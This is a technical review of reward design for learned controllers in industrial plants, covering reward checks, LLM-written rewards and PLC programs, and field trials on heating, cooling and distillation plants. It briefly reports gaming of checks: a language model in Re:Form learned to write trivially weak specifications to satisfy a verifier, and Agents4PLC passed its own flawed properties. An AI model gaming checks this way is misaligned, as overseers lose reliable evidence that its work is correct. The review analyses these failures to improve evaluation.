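A plant engineer who changes the algorithm or the discount factor should therefore test the reward again. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one that helps the algorithm learn it. The engineer can then tune the second without changing the definition of success. Their percentages may not apply to engineers who know their plant and have months to work on it. But a plant's reward usually has more than four numbers, and engineers may have no agreed measure of success to check it against. The managers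 of the cooling plants found it hard even to list their constraints.

### Checking a reward before training

Trial and error is the usual way to design a reward. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had used it for their most recent one. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight checks that can find faults more systematically:

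| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of working instead of measuring results, with no guarantee that this is harmless |
| Preference order | People agree that one run is better than another, but the reward ranks it lower |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts a higher chance of failure than people would |
| Loopholes | Trained agents repeat an unwanted behaviour that earns reward |
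| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something that people care about |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms measure the same result |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until the agent performed well |
| Incomplete description | The discount factor, step length or ending conditions are missing |

A reward that fails any of the top four checks is faulty, while the other checks only give warnings. Most of the checks need no training run.

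Knox and colleagues tested published rewards for self-driving cars. For nine rewards, they could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car a higher total reward. None of the nine, including one written for a racing game, required safer driving than the team estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

The preference check also finds a fault in r5, the full reward from the smart-factory experiments. Treated as an ordinary weighted sum, r5 gives −0.8 to an agent that obeys the emergency signal and finishes four tasks in 40 steps. Now suppose that another agent ignores the signal for one step and finishes in 28 steps as a result. Its total is

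4 × (1.0 − 0.2) − 28 × 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.6

The run that breaks the hard constraint gets the higher reward. An agent could exploit this only if a single step saved it more than ten steps, perhaps by getting it through a gap before a queue formed. Engineers can find the wrong ranking without knowing whether such a situation will arise.

To check risk tolerance, engineers calculate the failure rate at which acting and doing nothing have the same expected return. Suppose a good batch in the curing oven returns 10 points, an idle oven 0 and an overheated batch −100. If q is the probability of overheating, running the oven is worthwhile whenever

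10·(1 − q) − 100·q > 0

which holds for any q below 1/11. The penalty looks severe, but the reward still favours running an oven that overheats in 9% of batches. To bring the break-even rate down to one batch in 10,000, an overheated batch would have to return about −100,000. A penalty this large may stop an untrained agent from heating at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, much like the gradual introduction of rules in the smart factory.

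*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that such checks are impractical to do by hand in complex settings, because someone must think of the situations that reveal a fault. Software can help with the comparisons. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) scores a reward by how closely its ranking of sample runs matches a person's. In a study of 11 people on the hunger-and-thirst task, participants' success in choosing rewards that trained good policies rose by 41% with this score. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) notes that the score does not require a known true reward, so it can be used where none exists.

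### Language models as reward authors

A language model can do much of the trial and error in designing a reward. It writes the reward as code, other software trains an agent on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes two early systems that worked from the simulator's source code. Text2Reward relied on people to comment on each version. Eureka automated the revisions. It trained agents on a batch of rewards, then gave the model the most promising ones with a summary of how each term had changed during training. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on most of its tasks, but people still had to write the measure of success it used to compare candidates.

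Cardenoso and Caarls tried to remove this requirement with a system called LEARN-Opt. It works as follows:

1. The model reads a plain-language description of the equipment and a one-sentence goal, such as "Open the cabinet door", and writes eight rewards.
2. The software trains an agent on each reward in a simulator and records its behaviour.
3. The model writes three evaluation programs, each with its own measure of success, and these vote for the best candidate.
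4. The model receives the winner's code and scores and writes eight variations. This continues for five rounds.

The team ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks. They then trained new agents on each run's final reward, using four random seeds that neither system had used. The table compares the results with those of the reward supplied with the simulator:

| Task and measure | Supplied reward | Eureka, average | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
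|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (squared error × 1,000; lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Hovering a quadcopter (distance from target; lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Running on four legs (speed) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Running on two legs (speed) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Opening a cabinet (share of time open) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

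On every task, the rewards from each system did worse on average than the supplied one. Each system's best reward out of ten beat the supplied one on four of the five tasks, though some margins were small compared with the variation between seeds. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users need to run such systems several times. Ten runs of five rounds with eight candidates require training about 400 agents per task, which is practical only with a fast simulator.

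The best-of-ten figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the team chose each winner by its score on the same four seeds that the table reports. The scores came from measures written by people, so an engineer who had only LEARN-Opt's own measures might have chosen a worse reward.

Giving the language model a narrower job can limit the damage from its mistakes. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) have a model divide a robot's task into stages and write a function that estimates progress. This function serves as the potential in potential-based shaping, on top of a fixed bonus for success. By the shaping theorem, a poor estimate doesn't change the optimal policy as long as runs end with zero potential, though the guarantee still depends on a correct test for success. On some difficult simulated tasks, such as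 lifting a peg upright, the method succeeded almost every time, while competing methods succeeded less than 15% of the time.

### When the same model writes the evaluation

In LEARN-Opt, the rewards and the measures of success come from the same model and the same description, so one misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose an engineer asks for "20 minutes at 180 °C" and the model applies this to the air in the oven rather than the parts. Its reward and its evaluation would both use the air thermometer, and a batch with undercured parts would pass. Voting among three evaluation programs can cancel their individual errors but not an error they share. AutoSpec, which refines logical formulas, has a similar weakness because it assumes the original formula is right.

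Cardenoso and Caarls also tested a version of LEARN-Opt with measures written by people. For the four-legged robot, the average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01 and the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The results for the humanoid and the cabinet hardly changed, and pole balancing got slightly worse. Independent measures helped on some tasks, even though each goal took only one short sentence to state. They may matter more in a plant, where the specification is longer and easier to misread. For the oven, the laboratory coating test would be one such measure.

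### Proposals for industrial plants

These experiments involved simulated robots and standard control problems. The review *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* looks at manufacturing, where language models could choose actions, write rewards, carry messages between learning agents or plan their work. It considers language models promising for drafting rewards, interpreting instructions and planning at a slower, supervisory level. It finds no evidence yet that a language model alone can match a policy trained for the task in fast, decentralised and safety-critical control. The review proposes a three-layer architecture in which a language model interprets requirements, learning agents coordinate the work, and a separately assured layer carries out the actions. The architecture organises existing findings and provides no new guarantee.

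*LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) proposes a different use of language models, in which engineers still write the reward. Before training, a language model reads equipment descriptions and operating procedures and fills in cards with which action affects which measurement, in which direction and after what delay. A card for the oven might record that more heater power raises the air temperature within one to three minutes. During operation, recent data sets the strength of each relation between 0 and 2, with a default of 1 when there is no evidence.

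Actions enter the agent's value estimate only through these relations, so the agent should need less trial and error to learn what its actions do. However, the value estimate cannot account for an action that has no card. Zong and colleagues report no experiments, but they propose testing their hypothesis by shuffling the relations. If performance does not change, the documents are not helping.

### Training language models to write control programs

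A language model can also write the program that runs a plant's equipment. The model is then the policy, the program is its action, and a compiler, a set of tests or a model checker can supply the reward. These tools produce quick and consistent results, so this reward seems much easier to specify than one for running an oven.

Many programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run programs in Structured Text, a language defined in the international standard IEC 61131-3. In *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback*, Haag, Fuchs and colleagues at Siemens (2024) trained a model with 14 billion parameters to write Structured Text. They had few real programs to train on, so they first trained the model on about 2,000 examples that GPT-4 had translated from Python. The model then wrote 15 programs for each task. A compiler rejected those with errors, and GPT-3.5 judged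 whether the rest met the task's requirements.

The team paired accepted programs with rejected ones and used direct preference optimisation, a method related to reinforcement learning that makes the model more likely to produce the better program in each pair. After nine rounds, the share of programs that compiled had risen from 7% to about 70%. But only 39% both compiled and passed a final review by GPT-4, so more than two-fifths of the programs that compiled failed the review. The review was also lenient, since the team told GPT-4 that it "can tolerate minor mistakes or errors", and in a heater program a reversed comparison sign could count as minor. The team did not run the programs to evaluate them.

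*SLMFix* (2025) trains a small model to repair programs in specialised languages, with a reward that shifts from form to meaning:

r = (1 − p)·v + p·s

Here v is 1 if a program passes a syntax and type check and 0 otherwise, s measures its similarity to a correct program, and p is the share of the current batch that passes the check. Passing earns 0.8 points when 20% of programs pass but only 0.1 when 90% do, at which point similarity accounts for most of the reward.

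A formal verifier can check much more than syntax, but a model can still hack a reward based on it. In *Re:Form* (2025), a language model was trained to write formal specifications for existing code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The reward depended on whether the verifier found the code consistent with the specification. The model learned to write specifications so weak that almost any code would satisfy them. For example, almost any oven program would satisfy "the heater is either on or off". To counter this, the researchers added a reward based on logical relations between specifications.

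Several later systems for PLCs use checks to repair or filter programs rather than to train the model. In *SemaPLC* (2026), a program must pass a review against the specification, compile, and pass tests on a running controller before it is delivered. The company that uses the system reports that development time fell by 45% on average, but this figure does not measure correctness.

### What a passing program can still get wrong

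A PLC repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs, and each cycle is called a scan. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared generated programs with correct ones after every scan. Across eight language models and 301 tasks, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. For the longest programs, the gap between the two rates was 24 percentage points.

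One task was to program a four-bit shift register. When a new bit enters at one end, each old bit should move one place along. GPT-4o's program copied the bits in the wrong order, so the new bit overwrote all the others. After 1111, shifting in a 0 should give 0111, but the program gave 0000. A reset two scans later made the outputs correct again, so the program would have passed a test of the final state. A reward for similarity to a correct program could also miss this mistake, because the correct version contains the same assignments in reverse order.

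Such temporary errors were common. In a sample of 157 programs that compiled but misbehaved, checking only the final scan missed 98, and checking every fifth scan missed 34. A reward based on either check would have given full marks to the programs that check missed.

Tests that a model writes for itself can still be useful. Chen and colleagues had a model write tests in a separate session, before it generated any programs, and used those tests to choose among several repaired programs. This raised the share of correct programs from 75% to 83%.

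A program can produce the right outputs and still fail if the equipment does not respond as the programmer expected. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore connects generated programs to simulated machines. In one example, a program commands a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper needs slightly longer to close, the lift rises without the workpiece, even though every command came in the right order.

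OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which several jobs shared equipment. Of all cases whose programs passed a basic check of format and connections, 37% ended in failure or a safety violation. Newer models may do better. Kim and colleagues also adapted four published systems that generate and verify programs, including SemaPLC, but none consistently beat GPT-5.5 alone.

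One of these failures shows the danger of letting a model write both a program and its evaluation. The Agents4PLC system wrote a program for handing over a workpiece and the formal properties to check it against. Both required a sensor to confirm that the receiver had the workpiece before the gripper could let go. In the simulated plant, the sensor could confirm this only after the gripper had let go, so the program waited forever. It still passed every check because the properties contained the same misreading of the sensor.

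A reward based on the simulated plant would have penalised this program. But Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated machines with measurements from real ones, so a model trained on such a reward could learn to write programs that work only in the simulator.

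## Trials on a factory heating network and two cooling plants

A simulator can only partly test a reward, because the real plant may respond differently. Two trials on real equipment are reported in enough detail to trace requirements from the written list to the measured behaviour. In Darmstadt, Lademann and colleagues trained a controller in a simulator and then ran it on a factory's heating network. Luo and colleagues trained theirs, called BCOOLER, on data from the two cooling plants it controlled. The existing rule-based controllers at all three plants served as baselines.

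### The heating network and its five objectives

The ETA Research Factory, a testbed at the Technical University of Darmstadt, has a high-temperature heating network that supplies production processes and the building. The two combined heat and power units burn gas to produce heat and electricity, while the boiler produces only heat. The agent controls one heat store, and a second, the buffer, sits between the heat producers and the consumers. Electricity prices follow the day-ahead market, so a good controller could run the combined heat and power units when electricity is expensive and store the heat.

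The team judges every controller by five objectives, but only three of them have their own terms in the reward:

| Objective | Measure | Term in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | Cents per kilowatt-hour | Cost of electricity, gas and maintenance |
| Security of supply | Shortfall at the top of the buffer, against a target of 70 °C in production mode or 55 °C in building mode | Weighted penalty for temperature deviations |
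| Energy efficiency | Useful heat and electricity as a share of the energy supplied | None |
| System wear | Average run length of the heat and power units, which must be at least 3 hours | Weighted penalties for starts and for short runs |
| CO₂ emissions | Grams per kilowatt-hour | None |

Efficiency and emissions affect training only through the energy bill. This works as long as the cheapest way to run the plant also uses little fuel. A further penalty applies when a training run ends early.

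The three-hour action mask and the fallback to the rule-based program constrain the agent in addition to the reward. In production mode, the fallback takes over when the temperature in the middle of the buffer leaves the range from 45 to 85 °C. The lower limit is 25 degrees below the supply target, so the fallback prevents extreme temperatures but does not ensure a good supply. When the buffer is too cool for the factory but still above 45 °C, the temperature penalty is the agent's only incentive to deliver more heat.

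### Ninety simulated days and three real ones

The team compared the trained controller with the rule-based one over 90 days in the simulator and three days on the plant:

| Measure | Simulator, rule-based | Simulator, learned | Plant, rule-based | Plant, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
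| Average run length (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In the simulator, the learned controller cut costs by 18% and did better on every measure except run length. On the plant, its costs were about 4% higher than the rule-based controller's, and its supply shortfall was three times as large. Only its emissions were lower, by about 1%.

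The total rewards cover different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare. In the simulator, the learned controller averaged −15 a day and the rule-based one −20. On the plant, the learned controller averaged −99 and the rule-based one −32. The team attributes the learned controller's low reward on the plant mainly to the supply shortfall.

**The supply shortfall** most likely arose in the transfer from simulator to plant. The policy delivered heat more reliably than the rule-based program in the simulator but less reliably on the plant, even though the objective and reward were the same.

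The simulator had passed a reasonable test, with two-day totals for electricity and gas within 6% and 5% of the measured ones. These errors were smaller than the 13.3% and 11.6% that Lademann, Clement and colleagues reported for a 24-hour check in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*. But energy totals can be nearly right while temperatures are wrong at particular moments, and security of supply depends on temperatures. Several of the simulator's fitted parameters also ended up at the edge of their allowed ranges, which suggests the fitting was compensating for errors in the model or the measurements.

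The policy kept the heat store active all the time and switched frequently between charging and discharging, which may have made these errors matter more. In the earlier 24-hour check, both the plant and the simulator ran under the conventional controller, so the check is weak evidence of the simulator's accuracy under such different behaviour. The heat in the store is also hard to measure accurately with three sensors, because the water settles into layers of different temperatures. The trial did not isolate the cause, but a policy that depends so heavily on the store is especially vulnerable to errors in modelling it.

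**The second heat and power unit** stayed off throughout, both in the simulator and on the plant. Transfer therefore cannot be the cause. Nothing in the specification requires both units to run, so an idle unit is not a violation. The team's concern is that the controller did not take advantage of changing electricity prices, which was a main reason for using a learned controller. They suggest three connected causes:

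- The agent received current prices but no forecasts, so it could not tell whether waiting would pay.
- The reward's weights, together with the delay before savings appear, may have given too little support to long-term cost reduction.
- The discount factor gave too little weight to future rewards.

Choosing the weights, discount factor and observations is part of translating the specification, whereas difficulty with delayed rewards is a learning problem. The action mask may have added to the problem, since an agent that starts a unit must run it for three hours without knowing future demand or prices.

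To help separate these causes, engineers could simulate a simple rule that runs the second unit during the most expensive hours and score it with the training reward. If the rule scored higher than the trained policy, the agent would have failed to find a better option. A lower score would suggest that the reward, or the economics of the plant, gives no reason to run the second unit this way.

The shorter runs in the simulator look more like a result of how the specification was translated into a reward. At an average of 15.6 hours per run, 100 hours of operation involve about six starts, compared with about 23 at 4.4 hours. The learned controller still met the manufacturer's three-hour minimum, but the team also states that longer runs are better because they reduce wear. The penalty for starts was too small to outweigh the gains elsewhere, so the controller with more starts earned the higher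 total reward. Whether this is a fault depends on what the extra wear costs. If the operator would not accept that wear in return for the other gains, the weight on starts is wrong, and better training would not correct it.

On the plant, the run lengths were almost the same. But one unit can complete at most about six 10.8-hour runs in three days, so this average is based on very few runs.

Because the trial was short, its starting conditions also matter. The team controlled the operating mode, heat demand and electrical load, but could not give both controllers the same initial temperatures. If the buffer started 20 degrees too cold and warmed steadily over six hours, this would add 0.8 K to the shortfall in a three-day trial but only 0.03 K in a 90-day one, assuming the shortfall is a simple average over time. A cold start of this size would explain about a third of the 2.4 K gap between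 the two controllers. Expressing costs and emissions per kilowatt-hour makes unequal trials easier to compare, but does not fully remove the effect of heat already in the stores.

A longer trial that switched between the controllers several times would give a more reliable estimate. The published data, *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, also include experiments with two other kinds of controller. Model predictive control repeatedly plans ahead using an explicit model of the plant, while a market-based system has components bid to supply heat.

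### How BCOOLER chooses an action

BCOOLER was tested at a university campus and at a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site it controlled a plant that chills water to cool the buildings. Its reward is based on energy use, and its other requirements are constraints, 59 on actions and 24 on measurements.

A neural network with 25 outputs, one for energy and one for each constrained measurement, predicts the consequences of each possible action. The energy output predicts average power over the next 15 minutes. Because an average could hide a brief peak or dip, each of the other outputs predicts the highest value its measurement will reach in that time if the rule sets an upper limit, or the lowest if it sets a lower limit.

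The team trained ten copies of the network from different random starting points. Where the copies disagree, the prediction is uncertain. Every five minutes, BCOOLER then follows four steps:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all the action constraints.
2. It predicts energy use and the 24 constrained measurements for each combination.
3. It discards any combination that might break a measurement limit.
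4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a margin for uncertainty. About 5% of the time it explores, favouring options that are uncertain but might use little energy.

For an upper limit u, a combination passes the third step if

μ + α·σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction of the ten copies, σ is the standard deviation of their predictions, and α was set to 1. An invented example with a water temperature limit of 45 °F (about 7 °C) shows how this works:

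| Candidate | Predicted peak temperature | With margin | Predicted power | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.1 ± 0.4 °F | 44.5 °F | 500 ± 15 kW | 515 kW |
| B | 44.7 ± 0.5 °F | 45.2 °F | 470 ± 10 kW | 480 kW |
| C | 43.9 ± 0.3 °F | 44.2 °F | 490 ± 40 kW | 530 kW |

BCOOLER discards B, although B's predicted peak is below the limit. It then picks A over C because C's power prediction, though lower, is less certain.

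With this design, a large energy saving cannot compensate for a predicted violation, and the engineers do not have to set a penalty for each degree above the limit. But if all ten copies make the same error, their predictions agree and the margin is small.

### Finding out what the rules were

Luo and colleagues compiled their list of 83 constraints from earlier projects and many discussions with Trane and the facility managers. Some of the constraints were complicated. For example, the limit on one temperature was a linear formula nested inside two minimums and a maximum, and some of the values in it could change over time.

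The managers were willing to accept small violations of the measurement limits, which would normally suggest a penalty in the reward. But the team found it very hard to get specific penalty values from them. Setting a value requires an unusual judgement, such as how much electricity it is worth using to avoid being one degree above the limit for five minutes. The answer may depend on what else is happening in the plant. With 24 limits, the penalties would also have to be consistent with one another. In Darmstadt, the old controller's behaviour had served as a guide instead.

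Strict limits did not solve the problem either, because the team could not guarantee future measurements. The filter is a compromise in which the team treats every predicted violation as unacceptable but accepts that some predictions will be wrong.

During operation, the constraints sometimes left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Some rules used values chosen by the facility managers, and rules that were reasonable separately could conflict. Suppose one rule keeps a setpoint at or below 47 °F and another lets it change by at most 1 °F per step. If a manager lowers the limit to 45 °F while the setpoint is at 47 °F, the agent can only reach 46 °F in one step, which is still above the new limit. Each time BCOOLER had no permitted action, the old controller took over, and the engineers had to find the conflicting rules and ask Trane and the managers which ones were necessary.

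Other constraints were stricter than normal practice. The team regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with the old controller's. Several times they found that the old controller had taken actions that BCOOLER would also have taken if its constraints had allowed them. They worked with Trane to relax these constraints. Some measurement limits were also so tight that both controllers broke them.

These problems arose at the writing step, so more training would not have solved them. An agent that obeyed the original list perfectly would still have missed savings that the managers were happy to allow.

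But an action that the old controller took may still be unsafe in other conditions. For example, another rule in the controller's program may limit a setting to mild weather. A learned controller that is allowed to use the same setting could choose it on the hottest day of the year. Engineers therefore need to ask why the old controller's action was acceptable before they remove a constraint.

Even a well-chosen limit applies to a sensor reading, which may differ from the physical quantity. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main sensor used to measure compliance. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave a reading of 45 °F at the main sensor, the limit. This saved energy and was correct if the main sensor was accurate, but if that sensor had been reading too low, the water would have been too warm while the records showed full compliance.

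### Savings of 9% and 13%

The team tested BCOOLER by alternating it daily with Trane's rule-based controller for about three months at each site. They ignored the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand, compared the controllers within each group and averaged the differences.

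BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* attributes the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use complex, following the order in which the sites appear in the original paper. BCOOLER kept within the measurement limits about as often as the old controller.

Part of the saving came from balancing the electricity used by the cooling towers against that used by the chillers, which work less when the towers supply colder water. The old controller kept the tower temperature setpoint fixed. BCOOLER often chose a lower one, so the towers used more power but the plant as a whole used less.

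This is much stronger evidence of performance than the three days in Darmstadt, because each controller ran on many days and faced similar weather. Engineers had also tuned the old controllers while preparing the sites for the trial, which made the baseline harder to beat, so BCOOLER might save more at an average plant.

But the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was running close to capacity and the controller had fewer options. The tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, so the average savings over a whole year might be different. The team also retrained the controller every day and fixed software faults during the tests, and its savings grew over time. More data, the fixes and cooler autumn weather may all have contributed. The figures therefore do not show what the controller would have saved without engineers working on it.

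### Learning from the plant instead of a simulator

BCOOLER avoided the transfer from simulator to plant, but the outputs of its early networks did not depend on the proposed actions because the old controller had rarely varied its own. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the same lack of variation in data centres run under fixed rules.

The team found the fault by testing the network against facts cooling engineers already knew. For example, two chillers use more power than one when demand is low and less when demand is high. The engineers changed one action at a time and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as it should. They eventually tested a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into a score, which became the main criterion for deploying a new network.

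To improve this score, the team removed inputs that let the network predict well without using the actions. This sometimes increased the overall prediction error, which they accepted because the controller had to compare actions. The network still did not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. They solved this by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much.

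*Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* points out that agents learning on a working plant must explore cautiously to avoid overheating it, and that operators often want them to stop exploring sooner. The plant also changes over time, so data from last month may no longer describe it accurately. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt builds up and recover after cleaning, while sensor readings drift and then jump when somebody recalibrates the sensors.

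Lademann and colleagues plan to learn from recorded plant data, which would reduce their dependence on a detailed simulator, while Luo and colleagues suggest building simulators so that agents can gain experience before they reach a new site. Neither source of experience is reliable by itself, because the Darmstadt simulator allowed unlimited practice but gave a misleading estimate of performance, and the cooling plants provided real data but little of it.

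### Different answers to the same requirement

In both trials, the controllers had to avoid switching equipment on and off too often. The Darmstadt team combined its mask with penalties for starting equipment. At the cooling plants, chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Before turning one off, a controller must predict whether the others can meet demand for the next two hours, but BCOOLER's network predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The BCOOLER team therefore wrote fixed rules for the number of chillers and left the other settings to the learned controller.

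During the trial, BCOOLER had no control over the order in which the chillers started, because that order affects how evenly they wear over several weeks, which is far beyond the network's horizon.

Translating a specification therefore includes deciding which requirements the agent should handle. A mask can enforce a minimum run time, but the agent still needs enough foresight to choose a good time to start. Fixed rules based on engineering experience provide some of that foresight, but using them forgoes any savings that a better learned rule might have found.

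In Darmstadt, the researchers set the objectives for their own testbed, so the trial provides little evidence of how hard it is to get requirements from plant staff. It does show that a policy can earn a higher reward in a simulator but not on the plant. BCOOLER shows how much a specification may need to change once a controller follows it literally. Its policy never trained in a simulator, so the trial doesn't measure how much performance drops between simulator and plant.

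### Other recent trials

Comparable trials are still scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classes BCOOLER as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

Google's data centres are a less certain case. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that a well-known 2016 claim of a 40% cut in their cooling energy later drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The economics survey does not count the data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one Google used there.

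In *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2025), Zhan and colleagues reported that a controller trained on recorded data saved 14% to 21% of energy in a working data centre. This range is higher than BCOOLER's, but the sites and baselines differ, so the comparison does not show that the newer method is better.

Tests against other advanced controllers would help show whether reinforcement learning itself produces such savings. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), researchers ran each method for one month on a heat pump in an occupied house in Indiana. Model predictive control can save substantial energy but often takes a lot of engineering work, and the researchers examined whether reinforcement learning could reduce that work. Weather can differ more between month-long blocks than between BCOOLER's alternating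 days, so a comparison of energy use depends more on how the researchers correct for weather.

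## Controllers in continuous use and the safety systems around them

The trials in Darmstadt and at the two cooling plants lasted days or months. A distillation column in Japan has run under a learned controller for more than four years, so it better shows how such a controller fits into a plant's routine. Almost everything known about it comes from Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, and ENEOS Materials, which runs the plant.

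### The butadiene column

The column, at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, so the separation works well only if the liquid level and the heat supply are right. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026) explains that the column runs on waste heat from upstream processes and that steam makes up any shortfall. Using more waste heat saves steam, but every change in the heat supply also affects the liquid level.

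*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, covers a 2026 Yokogawa conference talk in which Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, described the project. The specification was to keep the level steady, keep the product within its quality limits and recover as much waste heat as possible. Weather and changes in the feed disturbed all three. Operators used to balance these aims by adjusting two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. According to Chai, earlier attempts to automate the valves with fixed rules and with model predictive control had failed.

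Sakura's team chose this column because conventional control had not solved its problem, and they did not want to replace controllers that already worked well. This was sensible engineering, but it meant the learned controller had to beat manual adjustment, an easier baseline than the well-tuned automatic controllers in the cooling-plant trials.

### From simulator to direct control

The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. It took 18 months to reach the end of its first long test, in four stages:

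1. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the controller on it.
2. They checked the controller against past and live plant data. As Yokogawa (2022) listed the checks, the team asked whether control was stable, what the controller would have done during past problems and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the team could not explain its behaviour or saw no clear energy benefit, they went back to training.
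3. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's distributed control system (DCS), the network of ordinary controllers that runs the process.
4. The team let the controller set the valves directly.

The third stage tested the specification as well as the policy. An experienced operator can reject a valve setting for a reason nobody has written down, and engineers can then add the missing requirement. This kind of review is useful because the managers of the cooling plants had found it much easier to recognise violations than to list their constraints in advance.

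From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran the column for 35 days (840 hours) with no manual takeover and no product outside its quality limits. The operators were nervous at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators later trusted it, and some staff now learn by studying its moves.

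An unfamiliar action may be a better solution or may exploit a fault in the reward, and operators in the control room can't always tell which. The plant's one useful way to distinguish them was to test the product against shipping standards, however high the reward was.

The column has stayed under learned control since then, through regular shutdowns and, according to Sakura, without any problems related to the model. Accounts differ on how much the controller changed. When it announced the controller's formal adoption, Yokogawa (2023) reported that the same model remained usable after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. The interview with plant staff describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown, and further work on a successor. The two accounts may concern different shutdowns, but in either case the same policy did not necessarily run for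 all four years of continuous use.

### The 40% saving

ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa report that the controller cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by about 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the Yokogawa announcement, the baseline is only the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level". The 40% figure therefore applies to one use of steam at one column, and the percentage saving for the whole plant must be much smaller.

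The announcement does not give the quantity of steam, the periods compared or any correction for weather and production rate. These omissions matter because the column is exposed to seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C. The cooling-plant trials dealt with this problem by alternating controllers daily, but the Yokkaichi comparison was with past manual operation. Weather alone is unlikely to explain a 40% saving, but the exact figure is uncertain.

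It is also unclear how much of the saving needed reinforcement learning. An operator who adjusts two valves every 15 minutes has to leave a safety margin for whatever happens in between. Any automatic controller that acted more often could reduce that margin. The earlier automation failed, which suggests that this was hard, but the published accounts do not include how much effort went into those attempts.

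A specification can tighten once a controller is running. The staff operate the column with a model that keeps the level within 5% of its target, and they would like to reach about 2%, a requirement nobody would have bothered to write under manual control.

### How FKDPP learns from few trials

The controller uses an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, or FKDPP. Yokogawa developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST) from KDPP, an earlier method for robots. Each part of the name refers to a way of learning from less data.

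*Dynamic policy programming* limits how far the policy can move in one update. In its standard form, the update is

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(η·Q(s, a))

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, Q is the estimated value of that action, and η sets the size of the change. Suppose two valve moves each have a probability of 0.5, and their estimated values are 1 and 0. With η = 1, the better move rises to about 0.73. A learner that always took the best-looking action would go straight to 1. With few samples, estimates are often wrong, so smaller changes do less harm.

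*Kernel* refers to how the algorithm estimates values. It stores sampled pairs of states and actions, each with a weight, and judges a new situation by its similarity to them:

Q(s, a) = Σ w_i · k[(s, a), (s_i, a_i)]

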